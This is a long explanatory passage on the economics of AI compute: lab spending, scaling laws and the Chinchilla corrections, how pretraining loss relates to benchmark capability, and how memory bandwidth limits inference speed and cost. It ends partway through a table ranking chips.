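Raising money has since become harder for companies whose shares have fallen. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* by 24/7 Wall St. (2026). Falling share prices don't cancel data centres already under construction, so any cutback would mostly affect the computing available from 2028. The laboratories' own spending was rising steeply before the fall. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion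 on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its sales had also grown quickly, reaching a reported annual rate of almost $45 billion in May, so it does not depend entirely on investors to pay for its chips.

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) uses a theoretical model to examine whether spending on this scale makes commercial sense. In it, a company with a monopoly chooses the size of its language model, the amount of training data and the number of tokens to sell. A larger language model trained on more data is better, so customers will pay more per token, but it also costs more to train and run.

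The result depends on γ, which describes how quickly customers' willingness to pay levels off as models improve. Willingness to pay rises in proportion to quality at γ = −1 and with the logarithm of quality at γ = 0, and it levels off sooner at higher values. Hao and Merrill assumed that price-performance grows 1.37× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, and calculated that a company should increase its training budget at most 7.6× a year at γ = −1 and 4.1× at γ = 0. They concluded that the current fivefold annual growth in training compute is too fast to maximise profit unless γ is about −0.77 or lower.

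This comparison mixes units, because the limits apply to dollars and the fivefold growth is in FLOP. Training costs have grown 3.5× a year, which is below the limit at γ = 0. Hao and Merrill's conclusion still partly holds, because the limit at γ = 0 comes from a separate and much looser formula. Under their formula for all other values, growth of 3.5× a year requires a γ of about −0.6 or lower, so customers would have to value better models almost in proportion to their quality. The model also leaves out competition, which could push companies to spend more than a monopolist would, and the possibility that better models speed up AI research.

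If laboratories run out of training data, the model implies that better chips instead shrink the most profitable training budget. The amount of data then determines the best size for the AI model, so a more efficient chip makes the same training run cheaper.

### Projections to 2030

Epoch AI thinks current trends can continue through 2030. If the largest training run grew 5× a year from Grok 4's in mid-2025, it would take about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP by mid-2030. At 4× a year, it would take 5 × 10^29.

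Hardware projections are lower. Human Progress quotes a study of more than 500 AI supercomputers that found that each year from 2019 to 2025, the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5× and their power needs and cost doubled. On those trends, the largest machine of 2030 would have two million chips, need 9 gigawatts, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. In nine months at 35 per cent utilisation, it could complete about 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP, a tenth of what fivefold growth requires.

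Construction has since outpaced that projection. The largest site had 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025, and growth of 2.5× a year would have brought the largest site to about a million by November 2026 instead of 1.5 million. But even if the largest site's capacity kept doubling every seven months until mid-2030, a nine-month training run there would reach only about 10^30 FLOP. The site would by then hold almost six times as much computing power as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. To sustain fivefold growth, laboratories would probably have to spread each run over several sites and use shorter number formats.

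To keep quadrupling their computing capacity every year, the leading AI companies would need a much larger share of the world's chips. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of all AI computing and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. They would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. From then on, their computing could grow only about as fast as the total supply. Even with better chips, fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers that feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

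## What additional training compute buys: scaling laws, loss and capability

Ten times as much training compute makes a language model slightly better at predicting text. Researchers can forecast that improvement fairly well before they start the run, but they are much worse at forecasting what the model will be able to do.

### A formula for loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Researchers then test it on text they held back. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the researcher looks up the probability of "chocolate". The researcher does the same for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability,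 and averages the results. This average is the pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity. At a loss of 2, the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^−2, or about 14 per cent.

A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss. The most widely used one is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other five numbers by training many small models and fitting the formula to their losses.

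E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because even a perfect model could not always predict which of several plausible words a writer would choose. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having limited data. With exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, doubling the number of parameters reduces the first of these terms by 21 per cent, and doubling the data reduces the second by 22 per cent. Each further doubling reduces the term by the same percentage, so the absolute improvement shrinks.

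Chip speed affects the formula indirectly, by limiting the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D). Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a budget of C FLOP limits N × D to about C/6. A faster chip raises that limit, and the laboratory must then decide how much of the gain to use for a larger model and how much for more data.

### Model size or more data

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published influential scaling laws for language models in 2020. They found that loss falls smoothly as a power of model size, data and compute. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, give the 2020 formula as

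L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Here the outer exponent makes the benefit of extra data depend on model size. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most new compute to train larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. The large models of the next two years fit this advice. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher had only one or two training tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

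Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the advice was wrong. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and four times the data, about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

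Researchers have offered several explanations for Kaplan and colleagues' mistake. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes it to their use of results from early in training, before the models had converged. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites two studies from 2024. Pearce and Song traced much of the discrepancy to Kaplan and colleagues leaving out the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. The table makes up a larger share of small models than of large ones, so omitting it distorts a trend measured across model sizes. Porian and colleagues reproduced the whole discrepancy with three technical differences, including the compute used by the network's last layer.

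Hoffmann and colleagues' formula also needed correcting. They had estimated the best split in three ways, and the third, fitting the formula above, implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale instead of 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula.

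| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

There were two errors. The published paper rounded β to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical run. One of the lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The corrected formula implies about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods. Its constants are still uncertain. The standard error of B, for example, is 1,293.

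### A worked example

Take the run from the section on training steps, with a budget of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. For a fixed budget, the formula gives the lowest loss when

N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

and D is C/(6N). The table shows the best loss with the corrected constants. In the second row, the laboratory spends the same money a year later, on chips that do 1.5 times as much computation per dollar. The last column gives e^−L, the typical probability of the right token.

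| | Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original budget | 1.2 × 10^24 | 105 billion | 1.9 trillion | 1.955 | 14.2% |
| One year of better chips | 1.8 × 10^24 | 130 billion | 2.3 trillion | 1.946 | 14.3% |
| Ten times the compute | 1.2 × 10^25 | 340 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.909 | 14.8% |
| No limit | – | – | – | 1.817 | 16.2% |

A year of chip improvement, which multiplies compute by 1.5, lowers the loss by about 0.01, and ten times the compute lowers it by about 0.05. Most of the loss is E, which no amount of compute can remove. The rest is proportional to C^−0.178, where C is training compute, so a year of better chips removes 7 per cent of it and ten times the compute removes a third. Halving this part takes about 49 times the compute. Better chips alone would take almost ten years to provide that increase, but training compute is growing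 fivefold a year, which provides it in about two and a half years.

The same formula can estimate the benefit of better methods. If Gopher had a quarter of Chinchilla's data, the formula predicts that its loss would be about 0.02 higher than Chinchilla's. Gopher's developers would have needed nearly twice the compute, divided well between model size and data, to close that gap. Choosing a better model size therefore gave DeepMind the equivalent of more than a year of chip progress.

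Small departures from the best split between parameters and tokens barely raise the loss. For Llama 3.1 405B's training budget, the formula gives an optimum of about 620 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. Meta used a third fewer parameters and 50% more tokens, which raises the predicted loss by less than 0.001. The smaller model is cheaper to run, which is why developers now routinely train models on more than 20 tokens per parameter.

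These figures extrapolate well beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, which had at most 500 billion tokens. With their original constants, ten times the compute would lower the loss by 0.06 instead of 0.05. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* concludes that the guidance on model size holds up under various changes to the data and method. But Videau and colleagues found that the formula goes wrong when a model has very little or very much data for its size, because it treats the two extra losses as independent. They raised the sum of the two terms to a power k:

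L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. On the three largest runs in the experiments behind the new formula, which were left out of the fit, the Chinchilla formula's average error was 5.2 per cent and the new formula's was 0.7 per cent. On a second set of runs, the new formula was barely better at the largest scale, with an error of 2.3 per cent against 2.5 per cent for Chinchilla. An error of 5 per cent on a loss near 2 is 0.1, twice the gain from ten times the compute in the example. Predicted differences between similar runs should be more reliable than the predicted losses themselves, because the errors partly cancel. At the compute of the largest models, though, the two formulas give values for the best number of tokens per parameter that differ by a factor of a hundred.

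### From loss to benchmark scores

A small difference in loss can accompany a substantial difference in what a language model can do. The formula predicts a loss only about 0.02 lower for Chinchilla than for Gopher, but Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

Loss is an average over all kinds of text. Spelling and common phrases make up most of that text, and a model learns them early. After that, a small drop in loss can come from large improvements on the few tokens that require a fact or a calculation. Most benchmark questions depend on such tokens, so scores can rise a lot while the loss barely falls. Scores can also stay at zero for a long time as the loss falls.

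In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, at which small models fail almost completely and larger ones suddenly succeed. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80 per cent of the time will score 11 per cent. At 90 per cent per token it will score 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent it will score 90 per cent. Steady improvement on each token therefore produces a sharp rise in the score, and most of that jump disappears if each correct token earns partial credit.

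This explains many jumps but does not make them easier to predict, and a user who needs a correct sum can't use one that is only partly right. The smooth loss curve may also hide real jumps. In a LessWrong discussion of the reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, one commenter suggests that the curve is the sum of hundreds or thousands of separate breakthroughs, which average out because each affects so little of the text. The commenter asks forecasters who extrapolate the curve to say at what loss a model will gain a particular ability. So far, they can mostly do this only for abilities close to ones they have already measured in smaller models.

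In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson fitted an S-shaped curve to MMLU scores against estimated loss. As loss falls, scores rise slowly, then quickly, then flatten near the top. This shape is common among benchmarks, so the same reduction in loss can raise a model's score by twenty points on one test and not at all on another, depending on how hard each test is for the model.

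### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is therefore useful only for a short time. Two models that both score zero, or both score 100, may differ greatly in ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined about 40 benchmarks to put some 200 models on one scale. Epoch AI's public version of this scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The method gives each model a capability c, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s. Leaving aside points for guessing, the expected score is

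score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

A model whose capability (c) equals the benchmark's difficulty (d) should score 50 per cent, and the slope (s) determines how quickly the score rises from there. A computer program searches for the values of c, d and s that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models that have never taken the same test can be compared as long as other models' scores link their tests. Chess ratings work in much the same way, except that here benchmarks take the place of some players.

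Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful, because the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. A score of 160 does not mean twice the ability of 80. Rankings also hide the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 in late 2025, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a gap smaller than the width of that range. On software tests alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164, so a single score leaves out differences that matter to users. Ho and colleagues add that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks without making them better at anything else.

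The index is still the best available way to compare models from different years. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score grew nearly twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering.

### The loss curves of late 2026

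Laboratories had long treated their pretraining losses as trade secrets. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most AI methods only make use of intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. He wants developers to use the loss as a common measure of progress and to agree on safety limits based on it.

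OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the most recent models. The typical probability of the right token therefore rose from 37 to 40 and then to more than 45 per cent. The losses on code are far below the scaling law's minimum, E = 1.817, because code is more predictable than ordinary text, and E depends on the kind of text and how it is divided into tokens.

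The fall was very uneven. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there was little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model. (The causes of the faster fall in 2026 are a question about algorithms as well as compute.)

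Some of the shape could come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the figures allow for this. The company admits that its sample of held-out code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that newer models train on more code, so they might improve on code without improving as much on other text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found little sign of this in 19 models with public weights. Their losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text rose and fell together. OpenAI's models could be different, but a sevenfold change in slope is too large to attribute to the sample without evidence.

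Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives a curve for its own models that also falls over time. Jared Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Each company measured its loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights (oaoage, *Anthropic の研究*, 2026).

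### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not measure the effect of the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. According to Raschka, a model gains its knowledge in pretraining, and the later stages help it access that knowledge.

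The difference can be very large. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. oaoage gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
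| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

oaoage labels the index AECI, so these scores may not match Epoch's ECI exactly. GPT-4.5 shows what better pretraining can do largely without the reasoning training that o1 and o3 received. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its score was 10 points higher, a substantial gain. But o3 gained more than twice as much with practically no change in loss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

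Using the same 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, ECI scores rose 6.9 points a year. The best public-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52 per cent, with a range of 35 to 75) would have happened without any fall in loss. The formula fits well, but the sample is small and includes no models from the leading closed laboratories.

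Reinforcement learning and long written reasoning also use a lot of compute, which a scaling law for pretraining doesn't count. An estimate of the value of better chips based only on such a law therefore leaves out everything the chips contribute after pretraining.

Loss can also overstate progress. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that progress on the ECI did not speed up in 2026 the way improvement in OpenAI's loss did. METR's researchers suggest this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, given the correct preceding text, while a benchmark often lets the model write pages of its own reasoning. A model could therefore improve a lot on loss and only somewhat on benchmarks. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says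 the note received less review than its usual research.

### Do the gains run out?

Gundlach and colleagues take the shrinking returns in the scaling law to their conclusion. They expect cheap "meek" models to end up nearly as good as the most expensive ones. In their model, a small developer always spends $1,000 on a training run. The leaders start with the same budget and increase it 3.57-fold every year. Each year, chips do 1.4 times as much per dollar and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient, for everyone. With the best split of parameters and data, the loss is

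L(C) = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^−0.155

A budget of $1,000 buys about 10^20 FLOP at the start. The small developer's effective compute then grows 3.92-fold a year (1.4 × 2.8) and the leaders' 14-fold, so after t years the gap in loss is

0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The gap grows to about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.03 after fifteen, even though by year ten the leaders are spending more than 300,000 times as much. It shrinks because both developers are approaching the same floor and the leaders get there first. Better chips speed up the convergence because they help the small developer when the leaders have little left to gain.

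Data from actual models partly support the argument. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models overall with the best that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use, and found that the gap in scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had narrowed a lot. When they compared models of a fixed size instead, the data were inconclusive, and the gap was, if anything, constant or growing. Because MMLU-Pro has a maximum score, models' scores on it will eventually converge even if their abilities do not.

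The weak point is the inference that a small gap in loss means a small gap in usefulness. Gundlach and colleagues themselves offer a test of this, calculating how much text an ideal observer who can see both models' probabilities would need to tell with 95 per cent confidence which model predicts better. The observer needs about 2.65 tokens divided by the gap. They stress that this number grows as the gap shrinks, but a gap of 0.03 still takes only about 80 tokens, a short paragraph. A gap of 0.01, which is one year of chip improvement in the worked example, takes under 300. AI agents now write far more than this in a single task, often many thousands of tokens.

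Small differences in accuracy matter more on long tasks because one uncorrected mistake can spoil the whole result. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5 per cent, it has an even chance at 138 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can manage, however low the rate already is. Task length has no upper limit, even though loss cannot fall below E. If errors fell in proportion to the part of the loss above E, ten times the compute would lengthen the tasks a model can manage by half, even though it lowered the loss in the example by only 0.05.

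Gundlach and colleagues found the same effect when they required several correct MMLU answers in a row. The more answers a task needed, the longer the big developers kept their advantage. Neither calculation proves that the advantage lasts in practice, because errors may not fall in proportion to loss, steps are not independent, and the error rate per step matters less if a model can correct its mistakes. But the calculations show that a flattening loss curve is poor evidence that usefulness is flattening.

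The convergence argument also depends on all models learning to predict the same human text. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could teach skills that human text does not contain, and they are unsure whether their model applies in those cases. The argument does not cover this kind of progress, such as the jump from GPT-4o to o3.

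## How memory bandwidth sets the speed and cost of running models

A language model writes one token at a time, and for every token the chips must read the model's weights from memory again. Reading usually takes far longer than the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth limits how fast the model can write. Bandwidth used to matter mainly for cost, but it now also affects what models can do, because the strongest ones write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

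### Writing one token

The model first processes all the tokens in a user's prompt in parallel, a stage called prefill. As in training, the chip applies each weight it fetches to many tokens, so arithmetic speed is normally the limit. In the next stage, decoding, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It must choose each token before it can start on the next.

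Attention also uses information about all the earlier text. For each token, every layer computes a key, which is used to calculate how relevant that token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information they receive from it if it is relevant. The chips store these lists of numbers in the key-value cache so that they don't have to compute them again. For each new token, the chips add an entry to the cache and read all of it.

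For a single user on a single chip, the top speed is therefore

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / (bytes of active weights + bytes of cache)

Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, takes up 70 gigabytes when stored as 8-bit numbers. If the text is short enough that its cache is negligible, an H100 can generate at most 48 tokens per second and a Rubin chip 274. For each token, Rubin needs 3.6 milliseconds to read the weights but only 8 microseconds for the arithmetic, so a chip with the same memory and a hundred times the arithmetic speed would be no faster.

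### Many users at once

Companies make better use of the chips by serving many users together, because one read of the weights then produces a token for each of them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a study for Epoch AI, gives the time per token on one chip as

time = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

where N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, b the number of users and C the chip's arithmetic speed. The two terms are equal when b = pC/2B, which is about 456 users for 8-bit numbers on Rubin. Up to that point, extra users don't slow anyone down, and the cost per token falls in proportion to their number. Beyond it, everyone waits longer and the cost stops falling.

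That formula leaves out the cache. Every user has a different text, so the chips must read each user's cache separately, and batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache they read per user. Mistral Large 2, for example, has 244 gigabytes of weights in 16-bit numbers, and its cache grows by about 360 kilobytes per token. The table shows the fastest it could run on eight H100s if communication between the chips took no time.

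| Length of each text | Users | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 1,000 tokens | 100 | 96 | 9,600 |
| 100,000 tokens | 1 | 96 | 96 |
| 100,000 tokens | 10 | 44 | 440 |

When texts are short, serving a hundred users at once produces almost a hundred times the output of serving one, but when texts are long, ten users get less than five times the output and an eleventh would fill the memory. Adding memory would not increase output much, because each token in a long text requires reading 36 gigabytes of cache, which limits the eight chips to about 745 tokens per second however many users they serve. At $2 an hour for each H100, those reads alone cost about $6 per million tokens.

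Larger batches can't solve this because attention does few operations per byte it reads from memory. In 16-bit arithmetic, it does about one operation per byte of cache for each attention head (a parallel copy of the attention calculation) that shares a given key and value. In the open models Erdil examined, usually between 4 and 12 heads shared each key and value. An H100 needs almost 300 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy.

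Even with short texts, prefill uses three to five times as much of the chips' arithmetic capacity as decoding at practical speeds does. Erdil points out that providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens by roughly the same factor.

Measurements on real systems show the same tradeoff between speed and cost. Nexithon Technologies reports that in MLPerf results from November 2026, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system gave each user 161 tokens per second when it handled five requests at a time. With 1,536 requests at a time, total output was 61 times as high, but each user received only 32 tokens per second, and some waited more than nine seconds for the first token.

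### The gain from doubling bandwidth

A company can also speed up a single user's output with tensor parallelism, which leaves each chip with fewer weights to read. But the chips must then exchange results about four times per layer, and these exchanges take longer as the number of chips grows. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, the time per token for a short text is

time = 2kt(√n − 1) + pN/(nB)

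where n is the number of chips, k the number of exchanges per token and t the delay for a message between neighbouring chips, about a microsecond. Adding chips shrinks the second term but increases the first. The sum is smallest when n = (pN/ktB)^(2/3), and the shortest possible time is then approximately

3 × (kt)^(2/3) × (pN/B)^(1/3)

For Llama 3 70B in 16-bit numbers, the best arrangement is 26 H100s, which generate 234 tokens per second. That is about ten times what one H100 could generate if it had enough memory to hold the model.

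The top speed therefore rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth raises the top speed by 26 per cent, and doubling the speed requires eight times the bandwidth. Halving the delay between chips helps more, raising the speed by 59 per cent. Erdil's full model also includes fixed delays for starting each operation, and Erdil concludes that doubling the bandwidth cuts the time per token by about 20 per cent at most.

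Larger models also tend to have more layers, and so more exchanges. If the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the parameter count, as it roughly does in practice, top speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the parameter count, so a model four times the size has half the top speed.

These rules fit the available data well for such a simple model. Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Starting from the smallest model's time, the square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Groq's chips had about 24 times the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's H100, which should make them 2.9 times as fast. They were generally two to three times as fast as the best service on NVIDIA chips. The match is partly luck, because the simple model leaves out several effects that happen to cancel.

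Higher bandwidth helps much more when texts are long. If the chips spend most of their time reading caches, doubling the bandwidth nearly doubles their output and nearly halves the cost per token. It has almost no effect during prefill.

### Reasoning, reinforcement learning and agents

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) treats 35 tokens per second as the slowest speed users will accept. At that speed, a reasoning model that writes 100,000 tokens before answering takes 48 minutes. More chips let a company run more chains of reasoning in parallel, but the second half of a chain still can't start until the first half is written. When a problem has a deadline, decoding speed therefore limits how many tokens of reasoning a model can write before it answers.

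Lower costs also allow more attempts. If a model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time and a program can check the answers, at least one of ten independent attempts will be correct 65 per cent of the time, and at least one of twenty 88 per cent of the time. Real attempts often repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller, and without a reliable check the model may not select the right answer.

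It is hard to determine how much of the recent progress came from longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures. But developers increased inference compute and reinforcement learning at about the same time, so the trend doesn't show how much each contributed. Those three measures also concentrate on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers. The fourth measure uses a test that allows five attempts at working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

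Reinforcement learning makes decoding part of training, because the model has to write its attempts before the computer can score them and adjust the weights. Writing a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so writing is a quarter of the arithmetic if the model trains on each attempt once. But writing takes between 50 and 63 per cent of the chips' time if training uses the chips as efficiently as prefill does and decoding uses them a third to a fifth as efficiently.

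By this estimate, memory bandwidth can matter more than arithmetic speed in reinforcement learning. Suppose that decoding is four times less efficient than training, that only bandwidth limits decoding, and that only arithmetic limits the rest. Doubling the bandwidth would then make the whole process 40 per cent faster, while doubling the arithmetic speed would make it 27 per cent faster. In pretraining, where arithmetic is the main limit, doubling the arithmetic speed would help more. Attempts in reinforcement learning also vary in length, so chips may sit idle while the longest ones finish.

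Agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task, handle long texts as well as producing long outputs. They keep adding the results of their searches and programs to the text, and they need access to all of it. NVIDIA cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, showing that a single agent request uses 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat.

Epoch AI estimated how much output the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if all of them had run Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. They could have generated 20 billion tokens per second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens. The estimate assumes that the chips process every prompt from the beginning, which overstates the computation needed for agents, because a system can keep an agent's cache from one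 step to the next.

But keeping the caches takes a lot of memory. WEKA and the cloud company Nebius tested eight B300 chips on 512 simultaneous coding sessions. According to Nexithon Technologies, the chips' memory was too small for all the caches, and 60 per cent of the prefill work repeated calculations the system had already done. When the companies added shared flash storage for the caches, output per chip rose 3.7-fold. WEKA sells data storage, so it had an interest in that result, but the test shows that a chip's memory capacity can matter as much as its bandwidth when running agents.

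### Designs that ease the limit

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, so the chips have less to read. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token, so for one user the chips read 16 gigabytes of 4-bit weights per token instead of 500. This advantage shrinks as the batch grows, because different tokens need different experts. If each token uses one expert in 32, chosen at random, a batch of 32 tokens needs about 64 per cent of the experts and a batch of 100 needs about 96 per cent. The chips then read nearly the whole model for each step, though they still do far less arithmetic than a conventional model of that size would need.

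Other designs shrink the cache. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.6 use, stores one short list of numbers per token in place of the full keys and values. DeepSeek-V3's cache takes about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth of Mistral Large 2's. In exchange, attention takes three to four times as much arithmetic during decoding. According to Erdil, this can make arithmetic the limit again for texts as short as 10,000 tokens. In Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200 chips, the arithmetic units are fully busy at about 870 users with 8,000-token prompts and at about 130 users with 25,000-token prompts. Beyond those points, larger batches don't increase output.

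Speculative decoding produces several tokens from one read of the large model's weights. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in parallel, as it would a prompt. The rule for accepting or rejecting each token ensures that the final text has the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. If the large model accepts 80 per cent of the drafted tokens, a draft of four yields about three tokens per pass. Erdil estimates that this doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost per token. Epoch AI puts the gain in output at 1.6 to 2 times for a complete request, including the prompt. The method helps only while memory bandwidth is the limit, because checking the drafts adds arithmetic.

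A rack of closely linked chips combines the bandwidth of all its chips. With expert parallelism, each chip reads only its own experts and uses them for a much larger pool of users. SemiWiki, summarising tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the advantage of a 72-chip rack shrinks for very small batches, because these run within a group of eight chips. The links also add delays. When Epoch AI adjusted its calculation to match 111 measured runs, it found about 5 milliseconds of overhead per step, so even infinite bandwidth would allow no more than 200 steps per second. The chips in those runs achieved about 65 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30 per cent of their peak bandwidth, and the bandwidth figure includes time lost to communication.

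*The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* puts the memory bandwidth of Groq's latest processor, which relies on on-chip memory, at 150 terabytes per second, almost 19 times the B200's. But Groq's earlier chip held only about 230 megabytes, so running Llama 3 70B in 8-bit numbers would take more than 300 of those chips. NVIDIA has since taken over Groq's chip team in a $20 billion deal, and OpenAI runs models on Cerebras's wafer-sized processors, as Peake notes in *AI Chip Architectures*.

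Prefill and decoding need different things from a chip, so a company can use a different chip for each. On 1 December 2026 Cerebras and NVIDIA announced a system in which NVIDIA's GB300 processes the prompt and Cerebras's CS-3 generates the output. Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) reports that the companies gave no benchmarks and named no customers. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that agents will need more of this specialisation, because the amount of arithmetic required, relative to memory bandwidth and capacity, varies widely between uses.

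### Ranking chips by the work they can do

Li's index of agent capacity, which Epoch AI published in November 2026 as the Inference Performance Index, ranks chips quite differently than arithmetic speed does. In this table, a GB300 in a 72-chip rack counts as 1.

| Chip | 8-bit arithmetic speed | Inference Performance Index |
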